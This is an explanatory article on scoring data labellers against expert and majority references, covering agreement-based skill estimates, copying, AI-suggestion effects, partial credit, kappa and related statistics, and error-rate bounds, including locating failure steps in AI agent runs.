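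Asking people how confident they are helps less. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, paired people who had answered separately and took the more confident person's answer. This usually worked well, but where most participants were wrong, it did worse than the better member of the pair. Koriat argues that this happens because people's confidence depends on how widely others share their answer, whether or not it is correct.

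Independence is also hard to achieve, because labellers who see the same blurred photograph or read the same ambiguous instruction tend to make mistakes on the same items. Dietrich (2008) argues that no single way of understanding the probabilities in the theorem justifies both of its conditions, and Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, describe a fundamental tension between them. The example with easy and hard items shows this tension. Labellers make their mistakes independently within each kind of item, but they are not competent on the hard items. Their 70% accuracy across all items makes them competent overall, but their mistakes are then not independent, because one labeller's mistake is a sign that the item is hard and that others probably got it wrong too.

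Even when both conditions hold, the majority can be less accurate than its best member. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* notes, citing earlier research, that this can happen when the people combined differ greatly in skill. If one labeller is right 95% of the time and two others 60%, and they err independently, a majority of the three is right only 82% of the time. On items where the other two agree with each other, the best labeller would match them just 67% of the time, while each of the others would score 59% against their own peers. These scores rank the labellers correctly, but the best labeller's score understates their accuracy by 28 percentage points.

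### Why accurate labellers resemble one another

*How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) explains why the ranking tends to be right. On a yes/no item, two people give the same answer if both are right or both are wrong. If a labeller is right with probability *p* and a peer with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). If the peer is right 70% of the time, a labeller who is right 90% of the time agrees with them on 66% of items, and a labeller who is right 60% of the time agrees on 54%. The better labeller still ranks higher, although a 30-point difference in accuracy produces only a 12-point difference in agreement.

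If the peer is right only 40% of the time, the order reverses. The labeller with 90% accuracy agrees with the peer on 42% of items, and the one with 60% accuracy agrees on 48%. Kurvers and colleagues show that when each person's score is their average agreement with all the others, the more accurate of any two people can expect a higher score as long as the rest of the group is right more than half the time on average, even if some of its members are not.

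The proof assumes independent errors and a very large number of items, so the team ran simulations without these assumptions. Groups of ten simulated people judged 10, 25 or 100 cases, and in some runs most of them followed an opinion leader. Agreement still correlated with accuracy in almost every setting where average accuracy was above 50%. The exception was when there were very few cases and the leader's influence was strongest.

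They then used four existing datasets in which the right answers had since become known, for instance because doctors had followed up the patients. In each dataset, they ranked the labellers by average agreement with the others and by accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | People | Items | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
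| Deciding whether a mammogram needs follow-up | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Diagnosing skin cancer from images | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Forecasting political and economic events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Saying which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

About 20 to 30 decisions per person were enough to identify strong and weak performers reliably. Strong performers made similar decisions, while weak performers disagreed even with each other. A person's agreement with the majority identified strong and weak performers about as well as their average agreement with other individuals.

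These are good results for a method that needs no answer key, but Kurvers and colleagues found that agreement was related to accuracy only on items where the majority was right. Agreement can therefore identify people who do well overall, but not those who get the hardest cases right. The average person was also well above chance in all four datasets. A researcher with an unfamiliar task and anonymous crowdworkers would need a separate reason to believe that their workers were too.

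Meir, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery*, extend the argument to any labels between which a distance can be calculated, including numbers, rankings, translations and outlines drawn on an image. They call it the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike but each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. When distance means squared difference, their main theorem can be put in words as:

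*expected distance from peers = the labeller's own error + the group's average error − 2 × the overlap between the labeller's bias and the group's bias*

Bias here means a tendency to err in a particular direction, such as always guessing too high. If the group as a whole has no bias, the last term is zero. The group's average error is the same for everyone, so the labellers furthest from their peers have the largest errors. If labellers share a bias, the last term reduces the distance between them without making any of them more accurate.

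Without a limit on bias, the theorem guarantees very little. Suppose the true value is 0 and nearly everyone answers 1. Labellers who answer −1 and 3 are equally far from the crowd, although the squared error of 3 is nine times that of −1. Meir and colleagues prove that this is the worst case. Distance from peers is certain to distinguish two labellers only if one has less than the average error and the other has more than nine times the average.

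*General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity*, an earlier and longer version of the paper, analyses multiple-choice tasks. The average accuracy needed for better labellers to be closer to their peers depends on how often two people who are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. If there are four options and wrong answers are spread evenly, this happens a third of the time, and average accuracy only has to be above 25%. If all the wrong answers go to one option, average accuracy must be above 50%, as in a yes/no task.

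Wrong answers are rarely spread evenly. The earlier version reprints the comments of an anonymous reviewer, who gives the example of asking for the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people who don't know it is Harrisburg will choose Philadelphia, some will choose Pittsburgh, and almost none will choose Scranton. If those three took 80%, 15% and 5% of the wrong answers, average accuracy would have to be above about 40%.

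To test the principle, Meir's team gave more weight to the votes of labellers whose answers were closer to those of their peers, which is one of the simplest ways to weight votes by estimated skill. With ten labellers and 15 questions, the version based on their multiple-choice formula made fewer errors than an unweighted vote on all 13 real multiple-choice datasets. The gain was tiny on some datasets, but on the best two it removed about a third of the errors. This is indirect evidence that closeness reflects competence, since weights unrelated to skill would not have helped so consistently.

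Similarity scores can mislead when one label is much more common than the others. If peers call 85% of comments harmless, somebody who clicks "harmless" every time without reading will agree with them 85% of the time. The 2024 paper with Meta therefore calculates a separate score for each label a person gives, since one overall score would hide how much their accuracy differs between labels. In one of its examples, label A is five times as common as label B, and everyone is right two thirds of the time whichever label is correct. An answer of A is then right 10 times out of 11, but an answer of B is right only 2 times out of 7.

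Meir, Nguyen and colleagues also convert similarity into an estimate of accuracy, using audited items for which they treat an auditor's label as the truth. The conversion is a straight line with only two unknowns, so fitting it does not take many audited items. This would correct the estimate for the labeller who is right 95% of the time but scores 67%, provided the auditor is right.

### Copying and shared influence

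Meir and colleagues concede in the 2023 paper that a group of workers who submit similar labels can raise their own weights. Suppose six honest labellers are each right on 80% of yes/no items, and four others do no work and submit identical copies of one sheet of random answers. An honest labeller agrees with each other honest labeller on 68% of items and with each copier on 50%, for an average of 60%. A copier agrees with the other three copiers on every item and with each honest labeller on half, for an average of 67%, so the copiers rank highest. Scoring each labeller against the majority vote of the other nine gives almost the same two figures.

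Four identical sheets are easy to spot if someone compares the labellers pair by pair. According to the earlier version of the paper, methods based on how pairs of workers' answers vary together can sometimes detect such cartels. Milder correlation between labellers is harder to detect and can arise without dishonesty. Labellers who trained together can pick up the same unwritten habits, and labellers who see the same AI suggestions can make the same mistakes.

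In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how AI suggestions affect people's labels. In their main experiment, crowdworkers read 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination and marked which of 20 themes each quote contained. Five people labelled each quote. One group worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, either listed below the quote or already highlighted on the screen.

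Full agreement among the five labellers rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% with highlighted suggestions. The paper gives the same two figures for the share of GPT-4's suggestions that all five accepted, so the increase may be only in agreement with the model. The usual majority of three out of five included 40% of GPT-4's suggestions when the labellers had not seen them, and between 81% and 87% when they had. One theme, that people base their decisions on data, rose from 4 quotes to 19 when the suggestions appeared as text.

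Showing labellers GPT-4's suggestions also made the model look better when it was scored against their majority vote. Its average F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the majority of unaided labellers and 0.79 against the majority of labellers who had seen its suggestions as text. The suggestions did not save time, but labellers who saw them felt more confident in their answers.

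There is no answer key for these quotes, so the experiment can't show that the suggestions made the labels worse. With 20 themes to keep in mind, the labellers may have overlooked some that GPT-4 pointed out. But the extra agreement came from a source that all five shared, so it is not evidence that their labels were right.

Shared suggestions can raise agreement while making the majority less accurate. Suppose five labellers and an AI model are each right on 70% of yes/no items, independently of one another. Each labeller then starts to copy the model's answer on a random half of the items. Each is still right 70% of the time, but the majority's accuracy falls from 84% to 75% because several labellers now copy the same mistakes. The share of unanimous votes rises from 17% to 35%, and any two labellers agree on 68.5% of items, up from 58%. A sixth person who ignored the model and was right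 80% of the time would agree with each of them on only 62%, and so would rank last by agreement despite being the most accurate.

Researchers who plan to use the majority vote as the reference therefore need to keep labellers from seeing one another's answers or any shared suggestion. If labellers have seen suggestions, their agreement is weak evidence of their accuracy.

### Repeating the vote

Researchers can also check a majority by asking a new panel to label the same items. Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker did this in 2022 with data from an earlier project that looked for mistakes in ten well-known AI test sets. An algorithm first picked out items whose labels looked wrong. For each item, five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork marketplace, then chose between the original label, an alternative, both or neither. The project accepted the original label if at least three of the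 five chose it. Wong and colleagues had five new workers judge each of these items from nine of the test sets, and compared the new majorities with the old ones.

For the three text datasets, the reliability of the majority votes, meaning the chance-corrected agreement between the old and new majorities, was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On one of the three, a collection of newsgroup posts, the two majorities matched on 76% of items, compared with 74% expected by chance. On IMDB film reviews they matched on 59%, compared with 56% by chance. If each review has one correct label, the two votes were wrong on at least 20.5% of the reviews on average. The six image datasets had higher reliabilities, between 0.38 and 0.58, but none reached 0.6, one of the minimum levels that researchers commonly recommend.

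The main cause was that individual workers hardly agreed with one another on the text items. When labellers are close to guessing, a vote of five is close to guessing too, as the 50% column of the jury-theorem table suggests. Scoring a labeller against such a vote would mostly measure luck and how often that person chose the more common label.

These figures come from one crowdwork platform a few years ago and an unusually hard set of items. Wong and colleagues point out that the results do not apply to the full test sets, because the algorithm had chosen items that looked mislabelled. Their replication also left out the example images that had helped the original workers with some tasks, and the pool of workers may have changed since the original experiment.

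They also ran a small trial with workers who had more experience and better records. Two panels of five labelled a sample of up to 100 items from each dataset. Reliability rose from 0.07 to 0.64 on Amazon product reviews and from 0.07 to 0.38 on the film reviews, but barely changed on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It now exceeded 0.6 on four of the nine datasets. On the review tasks, choosing better labellers helped far more than voting had.

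Other researchers can run the same test by collecting ten labels on each item in a sample and splitting them at random into two panels of five. If the two majorities often disagree, the vote is too unstable to score labellers against. If they nearly always agree, the vote is stable but may still be wrong, since a second panel would probably repeat the first panel's mistakes, such as placing Los Angeles west of Reno.

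## Choosing exact or similarity-weighted scoring

Whichever reference researchers choose, they must also decide what counts as a match. Labellers A and B have so far received no credit for near misses. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, but when there are three or more labels, some wrong labels may be closer to the right one than others, and researchers can give partial credit for the closer ones.

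To do this, they need a *similarity*, a number between 0 and 1 for each pair of labels, with 1 for identical labels. If *x* is the labeller's label for an item, *r* is the reference label and *n* is the number of items, then:

*similarity-weighted score = [s(x₁, r₁) + s(x₂, r₂) + … + s(xₙ, rₙ)] / n*

The exact score is a weighted score in which every pair of different labels has a similarity of 0. Partial credit can therefore raise a score but never lower it, so a weighted score of 85% is not necessarily better than an exact score of 80% from another study.

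### Where the similarity comes from

For labels on an ordered scale, the usual choice is a linear rule, which subtracts the same amount of credit for each step between the labels. On the three-point severity scale, labels one step apart get 0.5 and labels two steps apart get 0. A quadratic rule squares the distance first, so labels one step apart get 0.75. A tolerance rule gives full credit up to a set distance and none beyond it. All three rules treat every step on the scale as equal, so confusing "no problem" with "minor" loses as much credit as confusing "minor" with "serious".

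Categories can also form a tree. Essential AI's *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025), a collection of labelled web pages, uses subject codes in which 5 is science, 51 is mathematics and 512 is algebra. A labeller who files an algebra page under another branch of mathematics matches two of the three levels and could get two thirds of the credit. Agreement is usually lower at the finer levels of the tree. In Essential AI's tests, which used only AI models as annotators, one model's average kappa with two others was 0.92 at the first level, 0.86 at the second and 0.71 at the third. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had two AI models classify AI agents' mistakes. The models' kappa was 0.66 for the 10 broad families but only 0.30 for the 88 fine categories.

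Giving partial credit for a nearby category in a tree assumes that neighbouring categories are similar in the way that matters for the task. An edible mushroom and a deadly one can belong to the same genus, so a botanist and a cook would want different similarity scores for the pair.

If labellers can give an item several labels, researchers can compare each labeller's set of labels with the reference set. Jaccard similarity is the number of labels the sets share divided by the number of distinct labels across both. Suppose the reference for a comment is "insult" and "threat". A labeller who gives only "insult" gets 1/2, and one who gives "insult" and "spam" gets 1/3. MASI, short for "measuring agreement on set-valued items", multiplies the Jaccard value by 2/3 if one set contains the other, and by 1/3 if the sets overlap but each has a label the other lacks. The same two labellers would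 get 1/3 and 1/9. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used MASI because its labellers could give several labels. Essential AI used a more generous rule, under which two annotations agree if they share any label, so both labellers would get full credit. That rule assumes that one right label is enough, whereas Jaccard and MASI assume that a missing label is as bad as an extra one.

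Labels can also be free text, such as a sentence describing what is wrong with a chatbot's answer. Researchers can use an embedding model to turn each label and the right answer into lists of numbers, then measure how close the lists are. This works only if texts with similar meanings get similar numbers and a text close to the right answer is nearly right. "The dose is safe for children" and "The dose is not safe for children" share their topic and almost all their words, so an embedding model may rate them as very similar, although at most one of them is true. Unrelated texts can also score well above zero, so researchers should check the similarities against people's judgments before using them to give partial credit.

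The remaining approach weights each mistake by the harm it does. Researchers can divide the harm from a confusion by the harm from the worst one, then subtract the result from 1 to get the credit for that confusion. To do this, they need to know how the labels will be used. Suppose a company withdraws only the chatbot answers that a labeller calls serious. "No problem" and "minor" then have the same effect, so A and B each make two mistakes against the expert that affect what the company does (items 3 and 10 for A, items 7 and 8 for B), and both score 80%. If the company instead sends every answer with any problem to a reviewer, "minor" and "serious" have the same effect. A still scores 80%, but B's only remaining mistake is on item 3, so B scores 90%. The harm can also depend on the direction of the mistake, since missing a serious problem may be worse than raising a false alarm.

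### How partial credit changes the ranking

Under the linear rule, A still scores 80% against the expert, because both of A's mistakes are two steps off and earn no credit. B's three mistakes are each one step off and earn half credit, so B's score rises from 70% to 85%. B now ranks above A, although the labels and the reference haven't changed.

More generally, if an adjacent label earns credit *c*, B scores 0.7 + 0.3*c* and A scores 0.8, so B overtakes A when *c* is more than one third. Which should rank higher depends on whether three small mistakes are worse than two large ones, and we can't determine that from the labels themselves.

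Someone who had already seen the labels could therefore choose the winner by choosing *c*. Researchers should record the similarities with the labelling rules, before they score anyone, and justify them by the task. If they can't justify a single value, they can report the value at which the ranking changes. Readers who know that B is better whenever an adjacent label deserves more than a third of the credit can then judge for themselves whether it does.

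Partial credit also raises the scores of labellers who do no work. A labeller who answers "minor" every time scores 30% under exact scoring but 65% with half credit, because "minor" is never more than one step from the expert's label. Answering "serious" every time scores 40% under exact scoring and 55% with half credit. A scores 80% under both methods, which is 40 points above the better of these two constant answers under exact scoring but only 15 points above the better one under weighted scoring. Any report of a weighted score should therefore include the score of the best constant answer.

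### Near misses on an ordered scale

The scoring rule made a large difference for the webcam pictures of Mount Fuji. The author who relabelled some of them changed 54% of the labels, but Bible and colleagues report that, of the 161 frames given a visibility class both times, 94% stayed within one class of their first label. The other labellers' votes matched the reference exactly 49.1% of the time and came within one class of it 95.4% of the time.

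The 95.4% is less impressive than it looks because there are only four classes. Someone who answered "clear" for every frame would be within one class on all but the obscured ones.

Bible and colleagues also merged the classes into two groups, good (perfect or clear) and poor (cloudy or obscured). With these groups, the votes agreed with the reference 90.2% of the time, and the author, who labelled the 161 frames twice, put 89% of them in the same group both times. Allowing one step of error forgives any confusion between neighbouring classes, whereas merging forgives only confusion within a group. The most striking confusion was between cloudy and obscured. When the reference label was "cloudy", labellers chose "obscured" 59% of the time and "cloudy" only 21% of the time. That mistake would matter little to a traveller deciding whether to go and see the mountain, because both views are poor.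 Mistaking a cloudy view for a clear one is also a one-step error, but it could lead the traveller to waste a day.

The paper recommends reporting all three figures. It also suggests asking labellers for an estimate from 0 to 100 and deriving the classes from it afterwards, so that researchers could try different class boundaries without collecting new labels.

### Finding the step where an AI agent failed

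AI agents work through a task in steps, often dozens. When a run fails, developers want to know at which step it went wrong, so the label is a step number. Rahman and colleagues had two people independently mark the first mistake in 2,518 runs, and their agreement on the step had a kappa of 0.73. The best of six leading AI models given the same job found the exact step in only 26.8% of software engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs.

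Exact scoring may be too strict for this task, since a developer sent to step 41 instead of step 40 will probably still find the problem. *FALAT* (2026), which presents a system for locating such steps, reports exact accuracy of 22.2% to 29.1% on one set of runs, depending on the configuration. Accuracy rose to as much as 53.4% when any answer within five steps counted as correct.

The tolerance can also change which method looks best. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) compared giving a model the whole record of a run at once with having it judge one step at a time. Judging step by step was the most accurate with a tolerance of zero or one step, but giving the model the whole record became more accurate as the tolerance widened. A developer who needs the exact step and one who needs only the right part of the run could reasonably choose different methods.

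Both papers left out runs of ten steps or fewer because a wide tolerance would have inflated the results. In a ten-step run, someone who always answered "step 5" would be within five steps of the right answer every time. In a 75-step run, the same tolerance covers at most 11 steps, or 15% of the run.

If wider tolerance does not raise agreement much, the disagreements were not near misses. For example, in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted an agent many times from different points in its own failed runs and measured how often it went on to succeed. They call the step where its chance of success dropped most the decisive step. To test how precisely their method could locate that step, they simulated the procedure on 47 measured runs, using the measured chances of success as the answer key. They also had several AI models read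 the same runs and mark the first mistake. The table compares the results. For pairs of models, two answers of "no mistake" count as a match.

| Comparison | Same step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated estimate and known decisive step | 28% | 36% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Luna | 34% | 38% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 and OpenAI o3 | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and OpenAI o3 | 11% | 15% | 17% |

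In the simulation, many misses were close to the target, so scoring with a tolerance gives credit for them. But GPT-6.1 Sol and OpenAI o3 usually chose steps in different parts of the run, and no reasonable tolerance would make them agree. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chance of success also fell gradually over many steps instead of dropping sharply at one, so labeling a single step implies a precise location that the failure doesn't have.

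Shen and colleagues propose basing similarity on consequences, by scoring a marked step according to how much of the agent's chance of success was lost around it. GPT-6 Luna, a small model, ranked first by agreement with the other models' labels to within one step, but fourth by this measure. The best model's labels captured only 16% of the lost chance of success to within one step.

A fixed tolerance allows the same leeway on every run, although some failures are easier to locate than others. For *SearchAuditor* (2026), annotators marked both the critical step and a span of steps around it that would also count as correct. The person who has read the run therefore decides how much leeway to allow, and does so before anyone is scored. But each run had only one annotator, so the paper can't show whether a second person would have chosen the same span.

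### Correcting for chance

Chance correction deals with baselines more systematically. In Cohen's kappa, the score expected by chance is the average exact score a labeller would get if somebody shuffled their labels at random among the items. It is the sum, over all labels, of the reference's share of each label times the labeller's share of the same label. In the ten-answer example, the expert uses "no problem", "minor" and "serious" for 30%, 30% and 40% of the answers. A uses them in the same proportions, so A's expected score is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.34, and A's kappa is (0.80 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.70. B's proportions are 20%, 60% and 20%, which give an expected score of 0.32 and a kappa of about 0.56.

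Weighted kappa has the same formula but uses the similarity-weighted score. The expected score is then the average similarity after shuffling:

*expected weighted score = the sum, over every pair of labels i and j, of (reference's share of i) × (labeller's share of j) × s(i, j)*

With half credit for adjacent labels, chance agreement is 0.55 for A and 0.59 for B. A's linearly weighted kappa is (0.80 − 0.55) / 0.45, or about 0.56, and B's is (0.85 − 0.59) / 0.41, or about 0.63. Quadratic weighting widens the gap, with kappas of 0.42 for A and 0.73 for B.

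| Labeller | Exact score | Score with half credit | Kappa | Linearly weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| B | 70% | 85% | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Always "minor" | 30% | 65% | 0 | 0 |
| Always "serious" | 40% | 55% | 0 | 0 |

Both constant answers get a kappa of zero because shuffling identical labels doesn't change their score. A scores 80% with or without weighting, but A's weighted kappa is lower than A's plain kappa because A's shuffled labels would score 55% with weighting and only 34% without it. Chance correction removes the part of a weighted score expected from shuffled labels, but the ranking still depends on how much credit adjacent labels get.

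Krippendorff's alpha works with distances instead of similarities, and one can turn a similarity into a distance by subtracting it from 1:

*alpha = 1 − (observed distance / expected distance)*

The observed distance is the average distance between labels that different people gave to the same item. The expected distance is the average distance between any two labels in the data, whichever items they belong to. Alpha handles any number of labellers, items that some of them skipped, and any sensible distance, including one based on MASI.

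With linear distances, alpha is about 0.58 for A and the expert and 0.64 for B and the expert, close to the weighted kappas. But for the labeller who always answers "minor", alpha is −0.16, while kappa is 0. Alpha's expected distance is based on both people's pooled labels, and 13 of those 20 labels are "minor". Two labels drawn at random from the pool are therefore closer, on average, than the two labels on the same item. Pooling makes sense for measuring a panel's consistency, because all its members have the same standing. For scoring one person against a reference, kappa is easier to interpret, because its baseline is that person's own labels in a random order.

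### When one label is much more common

Kappa can be low even when people usually agree. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged individual criticisms from reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. Two scientists independently judged whether each of 568 criticisms by human reviewers was correct. They agreed on 84.7% of the criticisms, but kappa was only 0.12.

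This happened because the scientists considered most of the criticisms correct. The two figures imply that about 83% agreement would be expected by chance. If the first and second judges used "correct" equally often, each used it for about 90% of the criticisms, which would produce roughly this level of chance agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%). The scientists could exceed chance by only about 17 percentage points, and they exceeded it by two.

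Many researchers call this the kappa paradox and treat the low value as a flaw in the statistic. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.000 for samples in which one annotator always chose the dominant class. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, and the paper gives a kappa of 0.00 for both. If both raters use the same single label for every item, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), experts agreed 74% of the time on whether an answer was free of hallucinations, but Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was negative.

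Partial credit does not solve the problem. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, people rated summaries on a numerical scale. For one quality, their ratings matched exactly 78.6% of the time and were never more than one point apart, but linearly and quadratically weighted kappa were both −0.11. Two raters would produce the same figures if they both gave 11 of 14 summaries the top mark, and one rater took a point off one of the other three while the other rater took a point off the remaining two. Because they never mark down the same summary, they agree slightly less than they would if their ratings were shuffled.

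Other statistics give higher values because they define chance differently. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports two of them, prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa and Gwet's AC1, alongside kappa. The first assumes that all labels are equally common, so with two labels it is twice the agreement minus 1. AC1 uses an expected agreement that shrinks as one label becomes more common. With two labels, this expected agreement is 2 × *q* × (1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of either label. For the 568 criticisms, the first statistic would be 0.69, and Kim and colleagues report an AC1 of 0.81. They use AC1 as their main measure and describe agreement on correctness as almost perfect. *Exposía* (2026), a study of how people assess academic writing, instead uses raw agreement with quadratic partial credit as its main measure and alpha to look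 for problems.

*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) takes the opposite view of skewed labels, calling its kappa more honest than its raw agreement. The paper compared how two companies' AI models failed when recommending products, and assigned each failure to a stage. The two sets of stage labels matched 95.1% of the time, but about 96% of failures were in the first stage, so chance alone would produce 93.0% agreement. Kappa was 0.29.

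An example with an answer key helps decide between these views. Suppose 50 of 1,000 comments are harmful. A careful labeller correctly labels 90% of the harmful comments and 90% of the harmless ones. A careless labeller labels every comment harmless.

| Labeller | Exact score | Kappa | AC1 | Harmful comments found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 0.43 | 0.88 | 90% |
| Always "harmless" | 95% | 0 | 0.95 | 0% |

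The exact score and AC1 both rank the careless labeller first, and only kappa ranks the careful one first. Replacing kappa with AC1 because the labels are skewed would therefore be a mistake in a study that scores labellers on rare but important items. But kappa is a poor measure of how good the careful labeller is. With the same error rates, that labeller would have a kappa of 0.80 instead of 0.43 if half the comments were harmful. Researchers can use kappa to compare labellers who worked on the same items, but not to compare studies with different shares of each label. The usual descriptions of kappa values as "fair" or "substantial" are not adjusted for those shares.

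The last column of the table is more informative than any of the summary statistics. Researchers who score labellers against a reference can report accuracy separately for each reference label. If they are comparing two labellers and neither is the reference, they can report how often the second chose the rare label when the first did.

The published figures imply that when one scientist called a human reviewer's criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about one time in five, again assuming that both used the label equally often. For criticisms written by AI models, the other agreed slightly more than half the time. Raw agreement (84.7% for human-written criticisms and 87.6% for AI-written ones) and AC1 (0.81 and 0.84) are nearly the same for the two groups, but kappa is 0.12 for human-written criticisms and 0.47 for AI-written ones. The low kappa for human-written criticisms therefore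 reflects real disagreement as well as skewed labels, since the scientists agreed that most of these criticisms were correct but rarely agreed on which were incorrect.

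## Reading the gap between the two accuracy figures

Labeller A agreed with the expert 80% of the time and with the majority 60% of the time, while labeller B's figures were 70% and 90%. Arithmetic that holds for any task explains part of such gaps. The rest depends on how often each reference is wrong and whether the labeller makes the same mistakes.

### The disputed items set the limit

A *disputed item* is one on which the expert reference and the majority label differ. On every other item the two references give the same label, so a labeller who matches one also matches the other. Those items add equally to both exact scores, and the whole gap comes from the disputed ones:

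*score against the expert − score against the majority = share of items on which the labeller sides with the expert − share on which the labeller sides with the majority*

Both shares on the right count only disputed items. Neither can be larger than the disputed share, so the gap can't be either.

In the ten-answer example, the expert and the majority differ on items 7 and 8, so the disputed share is 20%. A sides with the expert on both items and scores 20 points higher against the expert than against the majority. B sides with the majority on both and has a gap of the same size in the other direction. The gap would be zero for someone who sided with each reference once, or who called both items "no problem", a label neither reference gave them.

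Switching references can change one labeller's lead over another by up to twice the disputed share. A leads B by 10 points against the expert but trails by 30 against the majority, a swing of 40 points. Researchers can calculate this limit before they score anyone, because it depends only on the disputed share. If the references differ on 3% of items, a labeller who leads another by more than 6 points against one reference must also lead against the other.

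The limit holds only if both scores cover the same items. If some votes have no winner and the study counts them as mismatches with the majority, those items also count as disputed. If each labeller has a different peer majority, each has a different disputed share. Partial credit can lower the limit. Under the linear rule, the gap can't exceed the average credit that the expert's labels would lose if scored against the majority. With half credit, that loss is 10 points in the example. A scores 80% and 70%, while B scores 85% and 95%.

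### Limits on the error rates

The same argument works if the ground truth takes the place of one reference. A labeller's accuracy is their score against the ground truth, so it can differ from their score against a reference only through the items that the reference got wrong. The share of those items is the *reference error*, and it limits how far the observed disagreement can be from the labeller's real error rate:

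*observed disagreement − reference error ≤ labeller's error ≤ observed disagreement + reference error*

This requires each item to have a correct label, but it doesn't matter how many labels there are or whether the errors are independent. The drawback is a wide range. If a labeller disagrees with a reference on 22% of items and the reference is wrong on 15%, the labeller's error rate could be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

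A second reference can narrow the range. Suppose we knew that the expert in the ten-answer example was wrong on at most one item and the majority on at most two. A disagrees with the expert on 20% of items, which puts A's error rate between 10% and 30%. A disagrees with the majority on 40%, which puts it between 20% and 60%. A's error rate must therefore be between 20% and 30%.

The disputed share also sets a minimum for the reference errors. The expert and the majority cannot both be right about a disputed item, so at least one of them is wrong each time:

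*expert's error + majority's error ≥ share of disputed items*

If the expert and the majority disagree on 20% of items, their error rates must add up to at least 20%, an average of at least 10%. (The same reasoning put the average error rate of Stiennon's researchers at 13.5% or more.) The expert could be right every time and the majority wrong on 20% of items, or the reverse, or each could be wrong on 10%. Anyone who believes the expert is right 95% of the time must accept that the majority is wrong at least 15% of the time. The disagreement sets no maximum on these error rates, because the expert and the majority may also both be wrong on items where they agree.

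### Independent mistakes lower the score

On yes/no items, if the labeller and the reference make their errors independently, a single figure replaces the range. The formula is the one that Kurvers and colleagues used to compare a labeller with a peer, with *a* for the labeller's accuracy and *r* for the reference's:

*observed agreement = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)*

A labeller who is right 90% of the time scores 78% (0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15) against a reference that is right 85% of the time. A perfect labeller would score 85%, and a random guesser 50%. Every 10 points of accuracy add only 7 points to the score, so a weak reference makes labellers look both worse and more alike.

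If researchers know *r*, they can solve the formula for the labeller's accuracy:

*a = (observed agreement + r − 1) / (2r − 1)*

For the labeller who scored 78%, this gives 0.63 / 0.70, or 90%. The result is sensitive to *r*, which researchers have to estimate separately. If they estimate the reference's accuracy at 80%, the same score implies that the labeller is right 97% of the time. If they estimate it at 90%, the labeller's implied accuracy is 85%. At 75% the formula gives 106%, which is impossible, so either the reference is more accurate than that or the errors aren't independent. The correction also magnifies chance variation. On 100 items, a score of 78% has a standard error of about 4 points, and dividing by 0.70 raises it to about 6.

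With three or more labels, the labeller and the reference can both be wrong and still disagree, so agreement is slightly lower than with two. If there are three labels and mistakes are split evenly between the two wrong ones, the labeller with 90% accuracy scores about 77%.

Medical researchers face this problem too. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, warn that researchers who treat a fallible test as error-free will overestimate the errors of the test they compare with it. They note that it is tempting to assume a senior clinician always makes the right diagnosis, at least compared with junior students.

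The methods they review treat false alarms and misses separately, which matters when one kind of item is harder to label than the other. For example, if the labeller and the reference both find harmful comments harder to label than harmless ones, both err more often on the harmful comments, so their errors are not independent across the whole set. Researchers who know the reference's false-alarm and miss rates can still correct the labeller's, provided the errors are independent within each kind of item.

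### Shared mistakes raise the score

Suppose a majority is right on 80% of items and a labeller always repeats its answer. The labeller scores 100% on agreement with the majority, 20 points above their real accuracy. The correction formula assumes independent errors, so it would increase the overestimate, putting the labeller's accuracy at 133%.

Whether a score is too high or too low depends only on what the labeller does where the reference is wrong. If they repeat the reference's wrong label more often than they give the right one, the score is too high. On yes/no items, this happens when they repeat more than half of its mistakes.

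Walter and Irwig expect shared mistakes to be usual, because clinicians with similar training tend to misclassify the same patients in similar ways. Estimates of error rates that assume independent errors are then too low. Walter and Irwig add that a person with a high estimated error rate may be no less skilful than the others, who may only look better because they share mistakes.

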